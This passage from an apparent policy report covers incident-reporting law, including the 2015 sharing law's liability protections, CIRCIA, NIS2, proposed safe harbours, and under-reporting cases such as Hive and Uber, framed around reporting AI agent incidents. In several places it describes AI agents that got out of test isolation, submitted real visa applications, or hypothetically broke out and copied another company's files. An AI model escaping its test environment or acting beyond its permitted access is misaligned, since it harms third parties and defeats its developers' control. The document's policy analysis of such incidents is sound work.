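A firm that shares with the government generally gets this protection only if it uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security, such as AIS or CISA's web form. Exceptions cover follow-up conversations about an indicator the firm has already shared, and a regulated firm talking to its own regulator about a threat. The U.S. Code, as published by GovInfo, lists seven "appropriate Federal entities", including the Departments of Commerce and Defense, but writing directly to one of them is not normally enough to block a lawsuit.

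**Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators of a threat and help one another prevent or investigate it without breaking antitrust law. This protection does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive plans. Two AI developers could share information about a flaw that let an agent escape a test, but an agreement to delay their next models would probably not be protected.

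Journalists and competitors cannot obtain shared indicators through federal or state freedom-of-information requests. Sharing an indicator with the government also does not waive legal privilege (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*).

Governments may not use a shared indicator to regulate or punish a firm's "lawful activities", though they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules. The word "lawful" makes it arguable whether this protects a firm that broke a rule. Prosecutors may use shared indicators to pursue some crimes, including espionage, theft of trade secrets and computer fraud.

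### A report with no attacker

The law's definition of a cybersecurity threat covers an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information in it. The definition does not require a human attacker, so it can cover an AI agent's actions.

A report of the visa applications would still be unlikely to qualify for protection. Submitting forms through a public page meant to receive them does not defeat any obvious security control, and applications that nobody processed did little to threaten the integrity of the State Department's records. The law also excludes actions that only break a consumer website's terms of service, which may describe much of what stray agents do. Anthropic could call the test's live internet connection a vulnerability, since the legal definition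 includes weaknesses in procedures, but that would protect only one line of the report. The useful part, about what the model did when the practice form failed to load, would probably be unprotected.

An agent that breaks out of a test fits the law better. Suppose it finds a flaw in the server that is supposed to keep it offline, gets through and copies files from another company. The flaw is a vulnerability, the route is a method of defeating a security control, and the stolen files are harm from an incident. The developer could share all of that under the law. The law would less clearly cover the agent's instructions, training history and written reasoning, which other developers would need to check their own models.

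A developer that sent such a report only to CAISI and the NSA, as the October 2026 practices ask, would not be protected from lawsuits because the report would not go through the Homeland Security channel. The 2015 law lets the president designate a second channel, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. For now, a developer could send the technical indicators to CISA first, then discuss them with CAISI as a follow-up.

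Firms that share may also face criminal liability. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports a debate over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, could apply to companies whose agents carry out unauthorised hacks. Existing law may not settle the question. Because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets prosecutors use shared indicators in computer fraud cases, a developer that shares them might be giving prosecutors evidence against itself.

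On 20 November 2026, GAO reported experts' concern that companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools because they are uncertain about liability. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO added that AI-specific threats are difficult to report under the 2015 information-sharing law because it predates generative AI. One of GAO's 16 policy options was long-term liability protection for sharing information.

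### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years and has since extended it for short periods. The lapse dates come from CISA guidance reported by Bureaucracy Times.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 sharing law |
|---|---|
| To 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force under the first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
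| To 30 September 2026 | In force under the second extension |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

The February extension was retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to Brown. Firms that shared indicators during a lapse therefore regained their protection, but they had to decide whether to share without being sure that they would.

The House passed its annual defence bill on 22 July 2026, and Section 1706 of the bill would renew the law through 2035. MeriTalk reports that the section would also define AI, update the government's sharing procedures and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. These changes treat AI mainly as a tool for attack or defence, so they may not help a developer whose agent misbehaved with no attacker involved.

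In the Senate, Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, says any long-term renewal must bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want a ten-year extension with no other provisions attached. The defence bill is stalled for other reasons. On 14 July a vote to begin debating the Senate's version failed 50–46, with Democrats citing military action against Iran and the size of the budget.

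By late November Congress had still not passed a long-term renewal, and the law was due to expire on 11 December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats poised to take control of both chambers in the next Congress. Paul would then lose his chairmanship, which might make renewal easier, but a bill not passed before this Congress ends would have to be reintroduced.

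Business groups have warned about another lapse. On 1 November, 35 associations urged negotiators to keep section 1706, arguing that defenders can share quickly only if they are sure of the law. An earlier letter, quoted by Federal News Network, said a lapse would put the Gold Eagle clearinghouse "fundamentally at risk".

There is little evidence that sharing fell during the lapses. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change without a long-term extension. The alliance's members are security companies, which trade in this kind of data and are perhaps the least likely to stop sharing it. The published yearly counts for AIS end in 2024, before the first lapse. That lapse coincided with a government shutdown, which could also have caused any drop in reports to the government that autumn.

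Evidence that the law increases sharing is also weaker than its supporters suggest. Brown, writing for a law firm that advises on this kind of legislation, credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecoms networks. But the FBI official Brown quotes in support thanked telecoms companies for inviting in the bureau's technical teams and did not mention the law. AIS had few contributors even when the law was fully in force. The law probably matters most to cautious firms that have never shared before, but nobody seems to have counted these firms.

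### Private meetings with officials

The 2015 law protects pieces of information, but conversations raise a separate problem. Federal law generally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and open their records, which would discourage a power company from describing its weakest substation.

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), using its power from Congress to exempt advisory bodies from these rules. Officials and representatives of each critical sector could then meet in private to discuss threats and plan for them. The exemption covered meetings and records, but did not protect companies from lawsuits over breaches.

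The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. Companies could still talk to officials one at a time, but lawyers had reason to worry about group discussions that produced joint advice. In 2026 the department replaced it with a framework called ANCHOR-CI.

Membership rules matter especially to AI developers because AI is not a recognised critical infrastructure sector. A company such as Google could attend as a technology firm, but a smaller developer might have no obvious way to join. Developers would also want written confirmation that the public-meeting exemption covers discussions of their own agents' failures as well as attacks on infrastructure.

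### From threats to relief

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and fix any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, according to Hoefer, the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents.

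An administration statement on the force's 12 November meeting, reported by CNA, said members had considered ways for critical infrastructure providers to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Michael also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

Accounts differ on who would get relief. An anonymous official told Bloomberg that the task force wanted to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, and had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, which relayed the story, also reported the official's view that agencies' enforcement standards may be outdated. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. A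 water company that an AI-assisted hacker broke into would qualify under the official statement and Geller's account, while a developer whose agent carried out the break-in would seem to qualify only under Bloomberg's.

Even the widest version would give a developer limited protection. The force can encourage agencies to hold back, but it cannot stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing. Twelve months is also short, since the federal government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty. Unless an agency promises in writing never to bring a case over a reported incident, it could wait for the relief to end and then bring one.

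Meanwhile, on 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, whose work includes organising criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. Given the talk of fraud in the visa case, a developer's lawyer would want to know the Justice Department's view of any relief before relying on it.

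### For and against a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a firm from certain penalties or lawsuits if it meets set conditions, such as reporting promptly. The 2015 law protects the act of sharing, and a safe harbour could go further by excusing some or all of the failure a firm reports.

Supporters can point to the visa forms, which Anthropic reported itself. Within days, a White House body was talking about fraud. Other developers may have concluded that looking so carefully was a mistake.

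Suppose an AI agent does $2 million of damage to several websites, and the owners have a one-in-four chance of tracing it to the developer. If the developer says nothing, it will pay $500,000 on average. If it reports the incident and the owners find out, it will owe the full $2 million. Staying silent therefore saves it an average of $1.5 million, which is likely to be far more than an analyst's helpful reply is worth.

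A full safe harbour would remove that $2 million bill but leave the website owners to bear the whole loss. The developer would also have less reason to pay for a properly isolated test next time. A company that had negligently left an agent connected to the internet could pay nothing as long as it submitted a form, which would be hard to defend to the owners.

Many business leaders outside the AI industry would probably object too. At a conference in early December, the chief executive of Kraft Heinz called for "a much heavier dose of responsibility" from those who create AI models, but was not sure who should pay for attacks, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026). Legal experts told Reuters that victims might sue the company that made an agent, the one that deployed it or the one that was breached. Protecting one of them from lawsuits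 would tend to shift the cost to the others.

Another option is to protect only the report. Courts would not admit it as evidence, but victims could still sue using evidence from elsewhere, including the developer's original logs if a judge ordered their release. In theory, the developer would expect to pay $500,000 whether it reported or not. But that holds only if the owners do not learn whose agent it was. A good warning would include which agent visited, when, and what to look for in their records, which is most of what their lawyers would need. If the centre left those details out to protect the developer, it would deprive victims of evidence.

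No rule can fully protect a developer from claims by people whom the centre has properly warned. The best compromise is probably for agencies to promise not to punish a developer for an incident it reported, while victims keep their right to compensation. For small events like the visa forms, where there is little to compensate, this would remove most of the legal risk. Developers would still have a reason to hide expensive incidents, so compulsory reporting makes more sense for those.

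The relief should also apply only if the developer reports the incident before anyone else finds it, which is easy to check. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A developer that reports only after being caught tells the centre very little, and excusing it would reward delay.

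In November 2026 House Republicans proposed a different way to separate learning from blame. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no regulatory power, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Victims could presumably still sue using other evidence. The board could work well for a few serious cases, but it would need a majority vote to open each investigation, so it would be too slow for an event like the visa forms.

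## Setting reporting deadlines: CIRCIA and NIS2

A developer that expects a large bill may stay silent however well the law protects its report. Hacked companies face the same temptation, and governments have begun to require some of them to report within a fixed number of hours. The two main examples are CIRCIA, a 2022 American law covering critical infrastructure, and NIS2, an EU directive from the same year covering "essential" and "important" organisations. NIS2 binds companies in the countries that have written it into national law. As of November 2026, CIRCIA's deadlines were not yet in force because CISA had not published the final rule.

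### How a deadline rule is built

People tend to describe these rules by their hours, as in "the 72-hour rule", but the hours are only one of seven things the drafters have to settle:

1. who has to report
2. which events they have to report
3. what starts the clock (the clock trigger)
4. how long they have
5. who receives the report
6. what they have to send afterwards
7. what happens to those who stay silent

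The event that starts the clock can matter more than the number of hours allowed. Suppose a thief breaks into a company's network on 1 March. A security tool raises an alarm on 20 March, an analyst concludes on 21 March that the break-in is real, and on 30 March the executives decide the damage is serious enough to tell shareholders. A 72-hour deadline would fall on 4 March if the clock started with the break-in, 23 March if it started with the alarm, 24 March if it started with the analyst's conclusion, and 2 April if it started with the executives' decision.

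Nobody could meet the deadline of 4 March, because nobody knew about the thief. If the clock started with the alarm, the company would have to report every false alarm. If it started with the executives' decision, the company could delay the deadline by postponing the meeting. Most cyber rules start the clock at about the time the analyst reaches a conclusion.

The right deadline depends on what the reports are for. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (April 2024), observes that rules written for national or economic security tend to have shorter deadlines than those written for privacy or consumer protection. This makes sense because a customer whose card number has leaked can still cancel the card a week later, but a warning can protect a bank only if it arrives before the same thieves rob it.

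### Whom and what CIRCIA would cover

CIRCIA gives an organisation 72 hours to report an incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. Congress set these two main deadlines in the statute but left most other choices to CISA. The details below come from CISA's 2024 proposed rule, and the final rule may change them.

The proposal covers any organisation that is in one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors and is too big to count as a small business. It also covers some smaller ones, including hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people and school districts with at least 1,000 students. Software makers of any size must comply if their product runs with special privileges on a computer, which might include the makers of many AI agents. CISA estimates that the proposal would apply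 to 316,244 organisations.

They would have to report "substantial" incidents. An incident is substantial if it causes any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise of a third party, such as a supplier

Under CIRCIA, an incident must "actually" jeopardise a system or its information (National Law Review, 2026). This excludes near-misses and is narrower than the general American definition, which includes imminent danger. The technician in the hospital example would have nothing to report, because she had found only a vulnerability. The hospital where somebody copied several hundred charts would have to decide whether the loss was "substantial".

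At public meetings in June 2026, CISA heard complaints that the word "substantial" is vague. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that several speakers expected companies to report too much and send the agency a flood of low-value information. Many speakers also wanted CISA to stop covering organisations based on size alone. CISA promised no changes, but it repeatedly asked speakers for exact wording and objective criteria.

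Reporting ransom payments involves less judgement. An organisation that pays a ransom would have to report it even if the attack was too small to count as substantial. A payment also has a date and a time, so it is clear when the reporting period starts.

### Reasonable belief

The start of the 72-hour clock is harder to determine. Mondaq's *PERSPECTIVE* (2026) gives the example of a water utility operator who notices a control system communicating with the outside world when it shouldn't be. The cause could be a badly configured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack on the water supply. By this account, the clock starts when the utility has some factual basis for believing that something reportable has happened, which takes more than the odd signal but less than a finished investigation. Somebody must have the authority to decide when that point has been reached, and a utility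 that has not chosen this person in advance will spend part of its 72 hours working out who it is.

A reporting deadline that runs from when an organisation believes it has been attacked has the awkward effect of starting sooner for careful organisations. A utility that checks its logs every day will form that belief quickly and have to report, while one that never checks may not form it at all. CISA could argue that the careless utility should have known, but only after hearing about the attack from someone else.

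### What the report would contain

The proposed report is long. CISA would ask which systems were affected, what the attackers did, which vulnerabilities and tools they used, what defences were in place, who might be responsible and how the response is going. It would also ask for a description and copies of any malicious software, and for the date of the earliest unauthorised activity, even if the incident only became serious much later. That date would not affect the deadline, but it would show CISA how long intruders go unnoticed.

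Few victims would know all this after three days. CISA would generally accept "unknown at this time" in a first report if the answer was given in good faith. The victim would then have to send supplemental reports promptly whenever it learned something substantially new, until it had fully dealt with the incident. When speakers at the June meetings objected to the 72-hour clock, CISA pointed to these later reports.

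Organisations would also have to keep their evidence for at least two years after their last required report. The rule would not require them to create records they do not already have, which could be a serious gap. Zack Finstad, of the security company Logically, told Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) that some systems keep only 30 days of information. A company with such a system that finds a break-in after 60 days has already lost the record of how the attacker got in.

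### Who would receive it, and what silence would cost

All reports would go to CISA through a web form. Congress made an exception for organisations that must already send similar information to another federal agency, in time for that agency to pass it to CISA by the deadline. The exception could save a lot of work, since more than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in effect in 2024. But it applies only where CISA has signed an agreement with the other agency, and in the proposal CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing ones.

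The proposal's enforcement steps do not include a fine for late reporting. If CISA had reason to think a company had hidden an incident, perhaps because of a newspaper story, it would send a request for information. If the company did not respond or its answer was inadequate, CISA could issue a subpoena, no sooner than 72 hours after the request. The company would have seven days to appeal. If it ignored the subpoena, the Justice Department could take it to court, and the government could bar it from federal contracts. State and local governments would be exempt from the requests and subpoenas. Anyone who knowingly lied in a report could face criminal penalties.

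If a company reported as required, nobody could obtain its report through a freedom-of-information request, and regulators could not punish the company based on what the report contained. A company that waited for a subpoena would lose these protections for whatever it handed over, and CISA could pass the material to prosecutors and regulators. The main penalty for silence is therefore that the same facts could more easily be used against the company. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule meant to collect information, but it may not worry a company that expects nobody to find out. The protections also do not cover claims over the incident itself.

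### What it would cost

CISA expects 210,525 reports over the eleven years ending in 2033, at a total cost of $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. That is about $12,000 per report, but companies would spend most of their share on things other than reporting. Their largest cost would be reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records and then reporting. The estimate works out at two reports for every three organisations over the whole period, so many of them would pay to learn the rule without ever filing a report.

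CISA would also need staff to read the reports. If reporting ran for eight of the eleven years, about 72 reports would arrive every day. CISA already triages roughly 82 incidents a day, so the rule could nearly double that work, unless many of the organisations covered already report voluntarily. The agency now has far fewer staff than when it wrote the proposal.

### Three missed dates

CIRCIA became law on 15 March 2022. It gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, so the final rule was due in October 2025. In August 2025 the government's regulatory agenda moved the date to May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported. CISA missed that date too. It held its public meetings in June, and in July it set September as its new target. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber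 incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

CISA also missed its September target, and on 1 October 2026 it sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. The rule was still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026). A review can take up to 90 days, in this case until 30 December, but the office has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, according to Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The text is not public. Organisations would probably have some months to prepare after publication, and National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

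Until then, no company has to report anything under CIRCIA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that only federal civilian agencies must currently report incidents to CISA. Everyone else may report voluntarily, using a form that CISA improved on 9 November. The form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, which should help analysts match one victim's report with another's. None of those categories really fits an AI agent that nobody directed.

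Congress set CIRCIA's reporting deadlines in 2022, and most of the argument since then has been about who must report, which events count and how to avoid duplicating other rules. If the rule takes effect in early 2027, the process will have taken nearly five years. If an AI reporting law passed today, left the same questions to an agency and moved at the same speed, it would take effect around 2031.

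### NIS2 and its three reports

NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in eighteen sectors, including energy, health, banking and cloud computing. Article 23 requires them to report significant incidents to their country's CSIRT or another authority the government has chosen. An incident is significant if it severely disrupted the organisation's services, cost it a lot of money or caused considerable damage to others, or if it could have done so. NIS2 therefore covers some events that CIRCIA would not because they caused no harm, and a separate article provides for voluntary reports of near-misses.

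The clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of the significant incident. It then owes three reports:

- Within 24 hours, an early warning says whether the organisation suspects a crime and whether other countries could be affected.
- Within 72 hours, an incident notification gives a first assessment of the severity and impact, with any threat indicators it has found.
- Within a month of the notification, a final report explains the probable cause, the damage and the repairs.

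The CSIRT may ask for updates in between. If the incident is still going on after a month, the organisation sends a progress report, then a final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The directive also requires the CSIRT, or whichever authority received the report, to reply without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of the early warning. The reply must include initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on limiting the damage. If the incident looks criminal, the CSIRT or authority should also tell the organisation how to contact the police. CIRCIA instead requires CISA to review reports of continuing threats immediately and send defensive measures to others who might need them, though the proposed form would let the victim ask for help. Both approaches are worth copying, but "where possible" allows a busy CSIRT to take longer than 24 hours, and an automatic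 acknowledgement would hardly count as a reply.

NIS2's fines are much heavier than anything in CIRCIA. EU countries must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for essential organisations, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones.

NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to companies only through national laws, which member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass. Almost seven months later, the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states because they had still not told it that they had finished. Germany's law took effect in December 2025. During that period, a company working across Europe could face a strict reporting deadline in one country and none in another.

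The other European complaint is about duplication, since companies may have to report one attack under several EU laws, using different forms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company would file once, and the system would pass the information to each authority entitled to it. The same package would extend the deadline for reporting personal-data breaches from 72 hours to 96 and end the requirement to report less risky ones. The single entry point would leave the NIS2 deadlines unchanged but reduce companies' paperwork during an emergency.

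### One attack, hour by hour

Imagine a cloud storage company with its headquarters in Texas, its main European office in Belgium and its shares traded in New York. It stores some documents for the Pentagon under a defence contract, and a Belgian bank runs its payments app on the company's servers. Belgium has already put NIS2 into national law. Suppose CIRCIA is also in force as CISA proposed it. All times are Brussels time.

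Monday, 06:00. The storage service stops working. The engineer on duty suspects a faulty software update.

At 07:00 on Monday, a cloud provider's service has been completely down for an hour because of a faulty update. The NIS2 reporting period starts whatever the cause, since a 2024 Commission regulation counts a complete outage of more than 30 minutes as significant for a cloud provider. CIRCIA's does not start, because a faulty update is not an unauthorised act.

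At 09:00 on Monday, the engineer finds a ransom note on a server that holds Pentagon documents. The company now reasonably believes that it has been attacked, which starts the reporting periods under CIRCIA and the defence contract.

At 10:00 on Monday, the bank classifies the failure of its payments app as a major incident. Under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, it has four hours to notify its supervisor. It calls the cloud company for details, but the engineers have few yet.

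At 15:00 on Monday, the company learns from its logs that a thief got in 19 days earlier with a stolen password and copied its billing records, including customers' names and home addresses. This discovery starts the reporting period under GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

At 20:00 on Monday, the company sends its early warning to the Belgian CSIRT. In two sentences, it reports that it suspects a crime and that customers in other countries have lost access.

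At 11:00 on Tuesday, the CSIRT replies that another firm found the same ransom note last week, and sends the internet address the thieves used. The company blocks that address.

Tuesday, 12:00. The company pays the ransom anyway, to get its customers' files back sooner.

At 17:00 on Thursday, the executives decide that the attack is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Their decision starts the countdown to the reporting deadline set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

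| Rule and who receives the report | Clock trigger | First report | Afterwards | Due in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: the bank's financial supervisor | The bank classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after awareness | Second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after that | Monday 14:00 (the bank) |
| NIS2: the national CSIRT or authority | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Notification at 72 hours; final report a month after that | Tuesday 07:00, then Thursday 07:00 |
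| CIRCIA, as proposed: CISA | Reasonable belief, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Prompt updates until resolved | Thursday 09:00, as a joint report |
| Defence contracts: the Pentagon | Discovery | 72 hours | Keep copies of affected systems for 90 days | Thursday 09:00 |
| GDPR: the data protection authority | Awareness of a personal-data breach | 72 hours | Missing details in stages; tell the people affected if the risk to them is high | Thursday 15:00 |
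| SEC: the public | The company decides the incident is material | 4 business days | Amend the filing as details emerge | The following Wednesday |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines can interact oddly. The ransom report alone would be due at noon on Wednesday. But a company that pays within 72 hours of forming its belief may combine the two reports and send them by the 72-hour deadline. The cloud company would do this and have until 09:00 on Thursday, 45 hours after it paid. Had it paid an hour after finding the note, it could have waited 71 hours. This option weakens the 24-hour rule, because a prompt report of a payment might help investigators trace the money.

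On Thursday the company has four reports due in eight hours, to four authorities that ask different questions about the same attack. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that during an attack "the last thing you need" is to send several forms to different places. His company sells compliance services, but his point seems right. Defence contractors would be the most affected, since about 72,000 of them already report to the Pentagon and would have to report to CISA too.

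The theft could also produce many more reports than the table shows. Suppose the thief had copied files containing personal data that the cloud company stored for 400 European businesses. It would have to tell those businesses without undue delay, and each would have its own 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. Regulators could receive up to 400 reports of one theft from businesses that know less about it than the cloud company does.

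The bank has the shortest deadline but cannot see the servers. By 14:00 on Monday, it could truthfully report only that its app was down and that its supplier had found a ransom note. Companies that build products on someone else's AI model would be in a similar position if they had short reporting deadlines and the model's developer did not.

### Short deadlines against long ones

A report after 24 hours has little detail and may be wrong, and staff have to write it when they are busiest. Waiting a month makes the report accurate, but by then it is mostly useful as a record of what happened. How useful either report is as a warning depends on how quickly the attackers move on to other targets.

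Suppose a gang uses the same trick on ten companies, one a day. The first victim reports when its deadline arrives, the CSIRT warns everyone the same day, and every company that gets a useful warning escapes. If the report comes after 72 hours and always contains a useful clue, it saves seven companies. If it comes after 24 hours and contains a useful clue one time in three, it saves nine companies when it does, or three on average. A report after a month saves none. If the victim sends both the 24-hour and 72-hour reports, the average rises to about 7.7, because the later report still saves seven companies when the early one contains no useful clue.

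These numbers are invented, but they show why the EU asks for reports in stages, and that the gain can be modest. Saving less than one extra company in ten would justify a two-sentence early warning but not a long form, especially since the CSIRT also learns whom to call. If one phone call raised the chance of a useful clue to two in three, the average would rise to about 8.3. But an analyst has to be available to make the call, and a centre that receives 72 reports a day cannot call everyone.

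CIRCIA also stages its reporting, through supplemental reports, but its first report is due two days later than under NIS2 and is much longer. Fein and colleagues think that CISA will keep putting speed first and may agree to ask for less information. Speakers at the June meetings worried that a thief who broke into CISA would find descriptions of many organisations' systems, controls and unrepaired vulnerabilities in one place. Leaving most of these details out of the first report would reduce that risk as well as making the report quicker to write.

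A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time before the clock starts. The thief in the example spent 19 days inside the cloud company, so a 72-hour report reaches the authorities about 22 days after the break-in. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would reduce that to 20 days. Better monitoring might have caught him in the first week, which would have saved far more time than any change to the deadline.

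## Why required reports fail to arrive or to help

A reporting deadline is useful only if organisations meet it and send information others can use. Disclosure rules have a poor record on both counts, though the evidence is stronger for some failures than for others.

### Hive's silent victims

In July 2022 the FBI got inside the systems of Hive, a gang that locked its victims' files and demanded ransoms. Over seven months agents stole the gang's decryption keys and gave them to hundreds of victims, saving them more than $130 million in ransoms (Kochman, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*, 2023). The FBI director found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had told law enforcement (The Record, *We hacked the hackers*, 2023).

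Estimates of under-reporting are usually guesses, because nobody knows how many attacks took place. Here the FBI could compare the gang's records with its own. The U.S. Department of Justice put the total at more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, so if only 20% of them reported, about 1,200 did not. But the 20% may not apply to all of them, since Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) ties the estimate to the seven months of the operation. The estimate also covers only one gang. Many of the victims probably had no legal duty to call the police, so the figure is better evidence about voluntary reporting than about how often companies break a reporting rule.

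A centre may be able to warn others even if only one victim in five reports. If each victim has a 20% chance of reporting, independently of the rest, the centre has an 89% chance of hearing from at least one of the first ten. But often only the developer knows about a control incident, so no one else can report it if the developer doesn't.

A centre can tell that reports are missing only by checking those it has received against a list that someone else made. Ransomware gangs often provide such a list by posting the names of victims who refuse to pay, and Manifold's ledger of public cases could serve the same purpose for AI. If developers had reported only ten of the ledger's 59 cases to the centre, it would know that it was missing most of even the publicly known cases.

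### What Europe's totals leave out

The EU has several years of official incident counts under the first NIS directive, which NIS2 replaced. *Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025), a summary by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, gives 1,276 incidents for 2024, up 18% from the year before. There is no equivalent of Hive's server to show how many incidents should have been reported.

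The first directive let each country decide which organisations were operators of essential services. Agence Europe's *Commission is doing its best to monitor network security directive* reports that national totals ranged from 20 to 10,897, with an average of 633. At that average, the EU's 27 countries would have about 17,000 operators, and 1,276 reports would be about one for every 13 operators. Most operators could have hidden their incidents, or they could have had nothing serious to report.

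Countries also disagreed on which incidents were serious enough to report. Schmitz-Berndt (2023), in *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive*, found that Luxembourg's regulator set a threshold for each sector, while in Denmark each sector set its own. Most countries gave no further guidance. Germany's law could cover an attack that the company had fended off, which the directive did not require anyone to report. The European Commission's 2020 evaluation, published by the Council of the EU, found that five countries had each identified at most one operator in the health sector.

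CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post by Otmar Lendl of Austria's response team, criticises the statistics that ENISA builds from these reports. For the first eight years the figures seem to cover only telecoms companies, and reports from the NIS sectors start in 2020. System failures long caused far more incidents than malicious acts did, but in 2025 malicious acts suddenly became the leading cause, and ENISA did not explain why. Attacks may have increased, but NIS2 was also coming into force country by country, with different rules about what to report. Lendl concludes that the numbers are not fit for making decisions.

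He also noticed that voluntary reports in Austria describe malicious activity much more often than compulsory ones. One likely reason is that the first directive required reports only of incidents that significantly disrupted a service, as ordinary breakdowns often do. A failed break-in disrupts nothing, but other companies would want to hear about it. A compulsory scheme with a threshold based on damage may therefore collect many reports that nobody else needs.

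When reports in one category jump, a centre should first check whether its reporting rules have changed. Lendl suggests plotting each country's reports by months since its NIS2 law took effect, instead of by calendar year. A jump at month zero in every country would suggest that the law caused the increase, while a jump in the same calendar month everywhere would suggest that attackers did.

### Uber's 2016 breach

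In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. They had found a key to Uber's cloud storage in its programmers' private code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC under oath about ten days earlier.

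Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC or the people affected until new management disclosed the breach a year later. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2025.

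State laws already required companies to tell people about stolen data, so a duty to report was not enough to prevent concealment. The conviction may affect individual executives more than a fine on the company would, because they would bear the criminal record themselves, while shareholders would bear the fine. But one case is weak evidence of how common concealment is, and this one came to light because the management changed.

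A company that conceals a breach often has to call it something else. Uber described its breach as a routine payment to researchers. A centre would usually find out from a third party, such as a journalist or a former employee, and it should count the incidents it learns about this way. It should also record when each organisation first knew. If the centre found out a year later, the delay needs an explanation, although a company may have an innocent one, such as a police request to wait.

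### Filings with little in them

Other companies report on time but reveal very little. In January 2024, a month after the SEC's rule on material incidents took effect, Microsoft filed a notice that state-backed hackers had been reading some employees' e-mail. The company had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to have a material effect on its finances. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar notice days later. In May the SEC official in charge of company filings asked companies to put such notices under a different heading, so that investors could see which incidents were material.

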